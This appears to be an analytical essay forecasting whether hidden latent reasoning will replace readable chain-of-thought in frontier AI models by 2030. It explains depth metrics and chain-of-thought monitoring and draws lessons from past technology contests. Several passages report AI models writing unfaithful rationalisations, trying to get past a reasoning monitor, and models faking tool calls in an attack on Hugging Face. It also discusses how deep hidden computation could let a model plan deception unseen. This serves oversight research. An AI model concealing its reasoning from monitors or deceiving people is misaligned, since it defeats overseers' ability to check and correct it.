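# Forecasting whether hidden reasoning will replace readable reasoning in AI, from past contests between computing designs

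## Reasoning in text, reasoning in hidden states, and the forecast at issue

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since 2024 the leading developers have also trained such models to reason at length before answering. The models reason by writing out a text, called the chain of thought, and reading it back in as input while they work. People can read this text, and developers run automated monitors over it to look for misbehaviour.

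Some researchers have built models that do part or all of this intermediate work in their internal numerical states, without putting it into words. This is called latent reasoning or, informally, neuralese. Its proponents expect it to give more capability for the same computing power. If the leading developers adopted it, people would see much less of how AI systems reach their results. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, knew of no frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) with a confirmed latent-reasoning design. However, Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts a September press report that attributed a mild form of latent reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

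### How a transformer writes one token

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron processes the information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Each layer produces a new list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state.

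After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, a step called sampling, and adds it to the end of the text. A single run through the layers is called a forward pass, and generating the next token requires another one.

When a model samples a token, it discards a great deal of the information in its hidden state. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, repeats a calculation from the forecasting scenario AI 2027. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, roughly what it takes to store one number during training, while the hidden state behind that choice holds thousands of numbers. Much of that information may be of no further use, so the ratio overstates the loss, but it explains why many researchers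 regard text as a bottleneck.

### Why long reasoning goes through text

Designers fix the number of layers before training starts, and in a standard transformer every token goes through each layer once. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, has 94 layers. The Aether essay counts five operations per layer that must happen one after another, which makes 470 sequential operations in a full pass through the model. A pass also does many operations in parallel, but it cannot complete a calculation with 1,000 sequential operations, each of which needs the result of the one before.

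Some reasoning does fit inside a forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin", and the researchers found a pattern of activity inside the forward pass that stood for Texas. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". So the model had gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down the first step, although a memorised shortcut also played some part.

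For longer chains, the direction in which information can travel matters. It can move up through the layers and forward along the text, because attention in layer 50 can draw on what the layers below computed for earlier tokens, but it cannot move down. Layer 1 can use what layer 94 has worked out only if the model writes a token that carries it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point. The written text serves as working memory. In a model like Qwen3, a thousand tokens can link up to 470,000 serial operations, with a readable word at least every 470 operations.

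Theorists have made the point more precise. According to Korbak and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a chain of thought is strictly more powerful than one without. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use circuit complexity, the study of how many dependent steps a calculation needs when any number of processors can share the work. If widely believed conjectures hold, some problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves in reasonable time have no shallow circuit, meaning one with few dependent steps. One such problem is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. These theorems concern problems that grow without limit, so they don't establish which practical tasks are too long for a given model.

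The layer count caps the number of steps in a pass, but it does not determine how much reasoning the model can do in those steps. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, so the share of tasks that require writing can shrink with no change of design. Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity, as opposed to a necessity, and consider it less robust because further training could remove it.

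### One problem, worked both ways

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka uses the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. A frontier model could probably answer immediately, but the problem is short enough to follow.

A model that reasons in text, asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21, might first write down 5 and 5. It writes that the sum is right but the product is 25 and should be 21. Those words become part of the input, so the next forward pass starts at the first layer with the failed attempt included. The model then writes 3 and 7, checks the sum and the product, and stops. A reader can see the answer, the wrong guess and the reason the model dropped it.

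A model that reasons in hidden states does the intermediate work on the same question in lists of numbers. Any candidate pair exists as a pattern in the hidden state. Further computation changes the pattern until it settles, and then the model writes "3 and 7", which is all the reader sees. Specialists would have to probe the model's internals to find out whether it ever considered 5 and 5, and even they may find nothing that resembles trial and error.

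There are two main families of design that make room for longer hidden work:

- A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before it writes the next one. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that Raschka describes, runs its 22 layers twice and so gets 44 layers' worth of processing, and it can still write an ordinary chain of thought.
- The other family carries a hidden state from one step to the next. In Coconut, which *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) presents as an early instance, the model's hidden state goes straight back in as the next input, where the embedding of a written token would have gone.

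The difference between them matters for the forecast because looping twice only doubles the distance between readable words, while a hidden state that returns to the bottom of the stack at every step can increase it for as long as the model keeps going. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this distance opaque serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that it had grown only slowly across open models in recent years. The paper's version of the measure mostly follows the number of layers.

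### Efficiency

Efficiency here means capability per unit of a scarce resource, and four such resources matter. Training compute is the arithmetic used to train the model. Compute per answer is the arithmetic each reply requires, which takes hardware time and electricity. Delay is how long the user waits, and it depends on the number of steps that must happen in sequence, which extra processors do not reduce. Memory holds the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and a cache of intermediate results for the tokens so far.

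A design can gain on one of these and lose on another. Raschka compares a looped model, which runs 22 layers twice, with a conventional model of 44 distinct layers. The looped model stores about half as many layer weights, but it does about the same amount of arithmetic, in training and in use, and needs a cache of the same size. Compared with a plain 22-layer model, the looped model is more capable. It needs considerably more computation per token, though it may need fewer tokens.

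Carrying a hidden state between steps might shorten the written reasoning, so that answers take less computation and time, but it interferes with training. An ordinary transformer can learn from every position in a document at once because the whole text already exists. If each position needs the hidden state of the one before it, the positions have to be processed in order, and hardware built for parallel work sits partly idle. The Aether essay treats this as one of the main obstacles and says that the known workarounds had not succeeded at scale when it was written. Anyone who calls latent reasoning more efficient therefore has to say which resource they mean and what they are comparing it with.

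### Legible and faithful

Legibility is the degree to which a person can read how a system reaches its result. For chains of thought, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) judges legibility by whether a typical person can follow the reasoning unaided. Muddled or mistaken reasoning passes if the reader can follow it. A separate property, coverage, is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the answer needed. A chain written in a language other than the user's can score zero on legibility and still have full coverage. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish legibility ratings from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which treats legibility as a matter of degree. That seems right, since developers already report chains of thought that drift from standard English.

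A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the computation that the model actually performed. Legible text can be unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the company's research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found parallel paths inside the model, one of which estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation is clear and its arithmetic is correct, but it describes a different procedure from the one the model used.

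The model gave that explanation after it had answered. The same researchers also compared the reasoning a model wrote before answering with its internal activity. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they found internal activity that matched the written intermediate step. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they could find no trace of it. When they gave the model a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that led to the hinted answer.

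Davies and Bearman distinguish this kind of rationalisation from two other failures. A model may need the extra forward passes from writing more tokens, while the words have little to do with the computation in those passes. Or its choice and order of words may encode content that an ordinary reader would miss.

Readable reasoning shows only part of how a model reaches its answer, but hidden reasoning shows much less. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete records and still think they are worth protecting, because on a task too long for one pass through the model, at least some of the working information has to be in the text. This argument holds for a standard transformer, weakens a little with each extra loop of hidden computation, and fails for a model that can pass hidden states along indefinitely.

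### The forecast, and what old contests can add

The forecast concerns whether the developers of the most capable AI models will move the models' long reasoning out of readable text and into hidden states within the next several years. A model that writes a short, tidy summary after long hidden work would count as such a move, but a looped model that still writes out its long reasoning would not.

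Engineering arguments have not settled whether hidden reasoning will replace readable reasoning. The Aether essay gives six reasons to expect the change and seven to doubt it. One reason to expect it is that a model that can reason in both text and hidden states can do everything a text-only model can and more. Among the reasons for doubt is that models can train on the world's written reasoning, but no comparable collection of hidden states exists. After considering all thirteen reasons, the essay's author was not much closer to a confident opinion.

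Past contests between computing designs offer another way to make this forecast. Engineers once argued over analog and digital computers, then over processors with simple instructions (RISC) and complex ones (CISC), and more recently over neural networks that use all their weights on every token and networks that use only a few. Each time, some well-informed people argued that one design was wasteful and would lose to a leaner one, while others pointed to the software, tools and skills built around the existing design. The outcomes are now largely known, so forecasters can check which arguments predicted them. They call a set of cases like this a reference class, take a starting probability from it, and then adjust for the details of the new case.

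The contest between recurrent networks and transformers closely resembles the present one. Before transformers, language networks were usually recurrent, meaning they carried a hidden state forward from word to word, much as some latent-reasoning designs do now. Transformers dropped this recurrence, which let developers train on all positions of a text in parallel. According to the Aether essay, parallel training has so far mattered more than a more powerful forward pass. A forecaster who considered only what each design could compute in principle would have wrongly picked recurrent networks.

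The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because in most of these contests nobody was giving up the ability to oversee the machine. A company that changed processors in the 1990s risked its money and its old software, but its engineers could inspect the new chip's workings about as well as the old one's. These cases can show how often companies switch for a promised gain in efficiency despite the expense and risk. They are weak evidence of how much efficiency a developer would give up to keep reasoning readable. The few cases in which readability was at stake, and direct evidence about today's developers, are a better guide to that. Incentives are also a problem, because much of the benefit of readable reasoning goes to people outside the company that pays for it. Davies and Bearman point out that a developer may hesitate to take on this burden without some assurance that its competitors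 will do the same.

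## Stating the question so that it can be settled

People already disagree about whether the change has begun. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, after the press described GPT-6 Astra's looped design, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, if the report was true. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, as quoted by Hashim. Adler and Pachocki could both be right, because Adler was concerned with whether any reasoning had moved out of the readable text and Pachocki with how much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that the industry needed "thoughtful technical specifications".

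A forecast of whether latent reasoning will win can't be settled until someone specifies which models count, the deadline, how much hidden computation is too much, and what counts as readable.

### Which models, and by when

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger gave one set of answers, with a prediction market attached, in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?* Roger asks about the first publicly announced AI system that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold, meaning that AI companies would do in 10 days what would have taken them 300 days with human staff and the AI tools of 2020. This definition picks out models whose reasoning matters a great deal, but it leaves the closing date open, so a forecaster has to guess how fast AI will advance as well as which design will prevail.

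*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, asks companies to disclose how their designs affect monitoring. It covers any general-purpose model inside a company if the model is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon a design more easily at an early stage. Prototypes are less suitable for a forecast, because outsiders seldom learn about them and a developer that tries hidden reasoning in one prototype has not adopted it.

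The forecast is therefore about the most capable general-purpose model available to the public at the end of 2030. Whether any leading developer will have released a model with hidden reasoning by then is a different question, and a yes is more likely because one company would be enough.

### Counting operations between readable words

By Roger's definition, a model has text bottlenecks if, while producing an answer, it never performs more than 100,000 "heavy" serial operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without passing the information through words or pieces of words. At least some human speakers must be able to understand the words, but the text does not have to be faithful.

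Roger counts two heavy operations for each attention block and two for each multi-layer perceptron, or four per layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96 layers, so a forward pass needs about 400. A looped version could therefore go through all its layers 250 times per token before reaching the limit of 100,000, which is generous. Roger notes that if a human neuron takes a millisecond to respond, a brain needs 1 minute and 40 seconds for 100,000 steps in a row.

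*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lowers the limit to 10,000, on the grounds that current models perform at most about 500 operations per pass and that 100,000 would already be a strong departure from them. At GPT-3's 400 operations per pass, a limit of 10,000 allows 25 loops.

Roger's full definition of "primarily using text" has a second condition, that the model perform at least a million serial operations before answering, which for GPT-3 would be about 2,500 tokens. This is meant to select models that think at length, but a model good enough to answer after 1,000 tokens would fail the definition even if all its reasoning were readable. A "no" to Roger's question would therefore not always mean that latent reasoning had replaced readable reasoning. For the forecast, it seems better to drop the condition and look only at problems that need long reasoning.

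### Opaque serial depth

The number of heavy operations also depends on what counts as one operation. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that it is unclear, for example, whether a normalisation step is a separate layer. They avoided this problem by using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

A circuit breaks a calculation into small steps called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, so gates that work side by side don't increase it. Adding four numbers takes a depth of 2, because two gates can each add a pair at the same time and a third can add the results. Adding *n* numbers takes a depth of about log₂ *n*.

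Many different circuits compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest:

depth of a network = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

Here C ranges over circuits that compute the same function as the network and have size at most polynomial in the network's number of weights. Without the size limit, any network would count as shallow, because a table listing the answer to every possible input can be built as a shallow circuit. Nobody can find the minimum for a large model, but any circuit that meets both conditions gives an upper bound on it.

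Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a simple function called a ReLU (1), for a depth of 2. In the second, each neuron does four multiplications side by side (1), adds the results (2) and applies the ReLU (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds (2), for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

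For a language model, the analyst marks the points that people can read, such as written tokens, and takes the longest path between them. That is the opaque serial depth. The team worked out upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, with *T* as the number of tokens in the context:

| Model | Depth at context length *T* | Depth at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
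| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Doubling the context hardly matters here, since it adds only 20 steps to the largest model's 11,662. But in a recurrent network, a hidden path can run along the text as well as up through the layers, so its depth grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With continuous thoughts, which feed the hidden state back into the first layer each time, the depth grows with the number of layers multiplied by the number of thoughts. If a model can keep unreadable memories from one conversation to the next, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits the depth.

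### Redwood's rules for what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice of readable points to the analyst. They suggest two ways to make it: test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they see at that point, or consider what training optimised that point to do. In September 2026 Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood, turned the second suggestion into rules. They call their version NLS depth, for depth between points rooted in natural language. A point counts as readable on three conditions:

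- The model learned in its first training to produce human-understandable material at that point. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
- Developers have not added to the range of outputs since then. A hidden state in place of a token breaks this condition, and so do invented tokens that correspond to nothing in human language.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its own hidden states.

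Ordinary later training breaks none of these conditions, even if it garbles the text. The researchers intended this. A company can work out NLS depth from its plans before it trains a model, but can only find out afterwards whether the text has stayed legible.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of *d* numbers and a context of *S* tokens, they give this approximation, in which each logarithm is rounded up:

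NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Most of the depth comes from long sums. Each layer has four consecutive sums over roughly *d* numbers and one over the *S* tokens. The 17 accounts for the shorter steps.

In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the model's depth, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Looping multiplies this total by the number of loops, and continuous thoughts multiply it by the number of thoughts.

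| Design | Heavy operations, as Roger counts them | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, one pass per token | 240 | 5,160 |
| The same layers, looped twice | 480 | 10,320 |
| The same layers, looped ten times | 2,400 | 51,600 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row | 240,000 | 5,160,000 |

Only the thousand continuous thoughts pass Roger's limit of 100,000, and even ten loops stay well under the stricter limit of 10,000.

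But multiplying by the number of loops can be too lenient. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument*, describes looped designs whose loops share one cache of intermediate results. The first loop on a new token can read what the last loop stored for an earlier one. Information can therefore return to the lower layers without passing through the written words, which could be filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that hidden depth in such a design would grow with every token. A promise to use only two loops is therefore not enough to classify a model, because its depth also depends on how the loops share memory.

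### What today's models measure

Sheffield and colleagues found no NLS depth above 17,000 among models that reason in text and have published weights. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, depth would reach about 2.2 times today's level by the end of 2030 and take more than eleven years to grow tenfold.

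These figures are comparable only when the same method produced them. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 in DeepMind's calculation by hand, 5,728 in DeepMind's automatic one, and 1,954 in Redwood's, which allows a single gate to do more computation. So Redwood suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same method. That would also let them keep their designs secret. Outside evaluators could check the figure by interviewing staff, and employees could have a channel for reporting a false one.

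Pachocki's "factor of two" is a multiple of this kind, but it is measured against GPT-4, whose design OpenAI has never published. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes another worry from Ryan Greenblatt, one of Redwood's co-authors, that the number of loops might be a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. The forecast has to use one setting, and the sensible choice is the greatest depth that customers use, which is also the figure that Sheffield and colleagues most want companies to track.

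### One model, two verdicts

Whether the reasoning of Google's DiffusionGemma counts as readable depends on the definition of readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token after another. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for every position, an average of the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by probability.

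*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) gives two figures for the model's opaque serial depth, depending on whether people can read the blends. If they cannot, all 48 steps form a single hidden path with a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the ordinary Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted DiffusionGemma. If they can, each hidden path ends at the next step and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

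The researchers then looked for evidence on which figure to believe. When they cut each blend down to the tokens with a probability above 3 percent, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so the useful information was in a few tokens per position. Next they checked what those tokens were, using 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85 percent of them matched or resembled a word that ended up at that position or close by, which means the blends mostly held guesses about the coming text.

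An exception arose when the researchers asked the model to continue a number series but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so the final text lacked a digit on which the later answers depended. Even so, automated monitors that read the finished text did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. This may be partly because the answers ran over many blocks, and the model passes only text from one block to the next.

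Engels and colleagues conclude that the blends are largely interpretable. Redwood's rules count them as uninterpretable because the model never learned such blends from human material, so Sheffield and colleagues list DiffusionGemma among the designs that substantially increase depth. Both positions are reasonable. Engels and colleagues tested what the channel carries today, and they warn that a different design or much more reinforcement learning could make it opaque. Redwood's rules concern what the channel could carry, and forecasters can apply them without waiting for test results. Rules fixed in advance are therefore the better way to measure depth for a forecast, though the tests are better evidence of whether a model's long reasoning has in fact become hidden.

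### Does a limit on depth restrain anything?

All of this assumes that a model with limited depth can do only a limited amount of hidden reasoning. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, doubts that limits of the size under discussion help much. In remarks quoted in the Astra essay, Irving reports putting the argument to experts in circuit complexity, who so far agree that a depth limit helps significantly only if it is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds, which the essay takes to mean hundreds of layers, "a fake bound". Such a limit resembles a company's statement that it monitors the chain of thought, with no mention of error rates.

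Theory gives this some support. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can recognise regular languages, which requires tracking a changing state. They can also tell whether two points in a network are connected, which underlies reasoning in several steps. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do either for inputs of every length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so, constant factors aside, a few dozen layers could handle very long inputs for these tasks.

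Measurements of real models support the same conclusion, though less firmly. The Astra essay cites a study of the tasks that models can do with no chain of thought, in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could handle tasks twice as long. The essay's writer, who worked on the study, is not very confident in the exact number. Deeper models also tend to have more weights, so some of the effect must come from size. If the figure were exact and due to depth alone, ten times the layers would allow tasks about 400 times as long, which is hard to believe of a model that only repeats the same weights. A quick post, *Tentative claim*, used the same study to argue that an eightfold increase in depth through looping would make monitoring nearly useless. The post now includes a correction, which retracts this framing as wrong and suggests that loops can supply only a small fraction of the dangerous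 increase.

The first reply to Irving is that complexity theory describes the best circuit anyone could build, while training finds much worse ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that practice is often highly inefficient compared with the theoretical optimum. They also cite experiments in which models struggled to get past a monitor that read their chain of thought, on tasks they could do well only by using one. Those models had roughly today's depth, so the present limit seems to restrain them somewhat. The second reply is that the forecast uses depth to tell designs apart, which is a less demanding use than a safety guarantee. Two loops and a thousand continuous thoughts differ in depth by a factor of 500, regardless of what either makes possible.

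Irving's objection still counts against a limit as high as Roger's. In July 2026 several OpenAI models that had faked some of their calls to outside software attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Astra essay guesses that twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough to plan a robust deception of this kind without writing anything down, but that 10 or 20 times GPT-4's depth might be.

### Three outcomes

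A line at ten times today's depth fits that guess. It also fits the growth figures, because ordinary scaling would not reach it by 2030 and a model beyond it would almost certainly have a new kind of design. With the 60-layer model as the yardstick, the line falls at an NLS depth of about 50,000. On the same scale the limit in *13 Arguments* comes to about 170,000, and Roger's to about 2 million. The most capable public model at the end of 2030 will then fall under one of three headings:

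- **Text, with depth near today's.** The model writes out its long reasoning, and its hidden depth is less than ten times today's. A model with two or four loops would normally belong here.
- **Text, with ten times the depth or more.** The model still writes out its long reasoning, but it can do a great deal of work between the words or in a hidden channel beside them.
- **Long reasoning mainly hidden.** The written text no longer contains most of the reasoning that hard problems require, although the model may add a summary.

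Latent reasoning will have replaced readable reasoning only if long reasoning is mainly hidden. Depth alone cannot establish that, because a model with a hidden channel might still write out all its reasoning. Settling the question would require testing how much of the reasoning still appears in the text.

Models may also keep reasoning in text that becomes unreadable. Under Roger's criterion, such a model would count as a hidden reasoner, since its words would no longer make sense to any human speaker. *13 Arguments* excludes this kind of drift from its definition, and garbled text does not add to NLS depth. The forecast counts it as text because no rival design would have replaced text, but anyone who mainly wants to oversee these systems would be in much the same position as if one had.

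## How to score an old argument about which design would win

A forecaster can write down the three outcomes for 2030 before anyone knows which will occur. People who argued over earlier designs rarely did this. They often gave no date, and anyone who scores them now already knows the result. With that much freedom it is easy to conclude that the arguments one likes were the ones that came true. Each historical case therefore goes through the same steps:

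1. Find a statement that someone published before the outcome was clear, and note its date.
2. Name the mechanism, meaning the reason the author gave for expecting one design to win.
3. Check whether the mechanism was real and how large its effect was.
4. Record which design people adopted for the job in question, and when.
5. Work out what decided the contest, which may be something that neither side mentioned.

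The argument then gets separate scores for the winner, the reason and the timing. An author can pick the right winner for the wrong reason, and the reason is more useful to a forecaster facing a new contest because it may apply again. The timing score is the gap between the predicted and actual dates, and stays blank if the author gave no date.

What happened to the losing design also matters. It may have kept a niche, become half of a hybrid, or survived inside the winner as a component users never see. The middle outcome for 2030, readable text with much deeper hidden work, would be a hybrid.

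The contest between two videocassette formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, can serve as a trial run. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) recount in *Path Dependence* that the American company RCA told Sony it preferred VHS because a Betamax tape then held only one hour, too little for a film or a football game. After both sides slowed their tapes down, Betamax could record two hours and VHS four. Home users overwhelmingly chose VHS, although Betamax had a two-year head start.

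Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's win to playing time. Puffert, in an encyclopedia article also called *Path Dependence*, describes research that partly credits JVC's strategy. JVC shared its format with several major competitors, the group quickly built large factories, and other firms then backed VHS because they saw it gaining support. So RCA was at least partly right about the reason. It was also right about the winner, although Betamax kept a niche among broadcasters, who found it better for editing. RCA's remark can't be scored on timing because, as Liebowitz and Margolis report it, it set no date.

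### Why the better design can lose

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of how a worse design can win, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a design becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This may happen because its makers learn from experience, for example, or because its users benefit from being compatible with one another.

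In one version, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B. Their payoff depends on how many people have already chosen the same design:

| Earlier adopters of the same design | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because it offers 10 and B offers 4. By the second adopter's turn, A has improved slightly and B still offers 4, so the second chooses A as well. Nobody chooses B, although it would overtake A if enough people used it. If each adopter's payoff is fixed when they choose, a hundred adopters of A receive 1,495 in total, whereas a hundred adopters of B would have received 1,885.

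Arthur's main version adds chance. Half the adopters start out valuing A at 10 and B at 8, the other half have the opposite preference, and they arrive in random order. Each earlier adoption adds 0.1 to a design's value. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead is worth more than the 2 points by which B's supporters prefer B, so they choose A too, and so does everyone after them. B can lock in the market in the same way. Until then the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, a comparison that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* works out in detail. The chance that A wins is roughly

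(A's current lead + 20) / 40

A design's chance of winning is one half from a level start and three quarters with a lead of ten. If A's supporters value it at 12 instead of 10, A is the better design on average, and B needs a lead of more than 40 to win over A's supporters. But B still wins about one time in three from a level start.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that nobody owns either design, adopters don't look ahead, and the gains from adoption never run out. In an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that two designs can share the market if those gains level off. He also warned historians against assuming that a winner must have been superior. Petrol cars took the lead over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better. Arthur thought steam might have been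 preferable if engineers had developed it properly.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes a cause specific to computing. A research idea can succeed because the chips and software of the day happen to suit it, whatever its merits. Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the networks depend on multiplying large matrices, which the general-purpose processors of the time did badly because data moved too slowly to and from memory. Graphics chips, designed for games and animation, could do many of the multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to classify pictures of cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

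Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. A scorer should therefore ask for evidence that the losing design did well once the hardware changed. Neural networks meet that test, but capsule networks have not. Capsule networks are a computer vision design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and very poorly on graphics chips, but they may have had other faults. The paper *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that today's chips may favour transformers over text diffusion, the family that includes DiffusionGemma, but this is also a conjecture.

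The hardware lottery also affects timing. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. A design poorly suited to existing chips may have to wait that long even after a company decides to back it, which takes up much of the time left before the end of 2030.

### The trouble with the QWERTY story

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that typists were stuck with the QWERTY layout although a better one, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, was available. As evidence, he cited wartime US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

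In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their 1996 Reason article, *Typing Errors*, describes their great difficulty finding the report of a Navy experiment on retraining typists. In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and sped up by 75 percent, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY sped up by 28 percent. But the report compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, the experiment was run by Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent.

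That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists trained on the new keyboard for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. When they continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, the QWERTY group improved faster.

Liebowitz and Margolis also object to Arthur's model because an owner of design B in the table above could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. Adopters who expected a hundred others to follow would choose B without being paid. An inferior design should therefore survive only if replacing it would cost more than the benefit of switching. An experiment gives this some support. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the economists Hossain and Morgan, who staged sixty contests between platforms in a laboratory and never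 saw subjects get stuck on the worse one. But those subjects could learn which platform was better by playing, which engineers choosing between two unfinished designs often can't do.

Puffert accepts that switching keyboards would not be worth the cost, but thinks history influenced the choice. Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument that QWERTY first won because typing schools taught touch-typing on it before they taught it on other layouts. An ergonomics expert whom Puffert consulted estimates that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives, a much smaller difference than the Navy reported.

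Puffert's strongest case of lock-in is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. According to the economic historian Peter Scott, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, regulations protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons were replaced only after the government had nationalised the railways and the coal industry. Liebowitz and Margolis cite another historian, who considered the small wagons efficient for local conditions. Puffert replies that this historian, who estimated smaller savings, assumed that ownership and regulation would stay the same.

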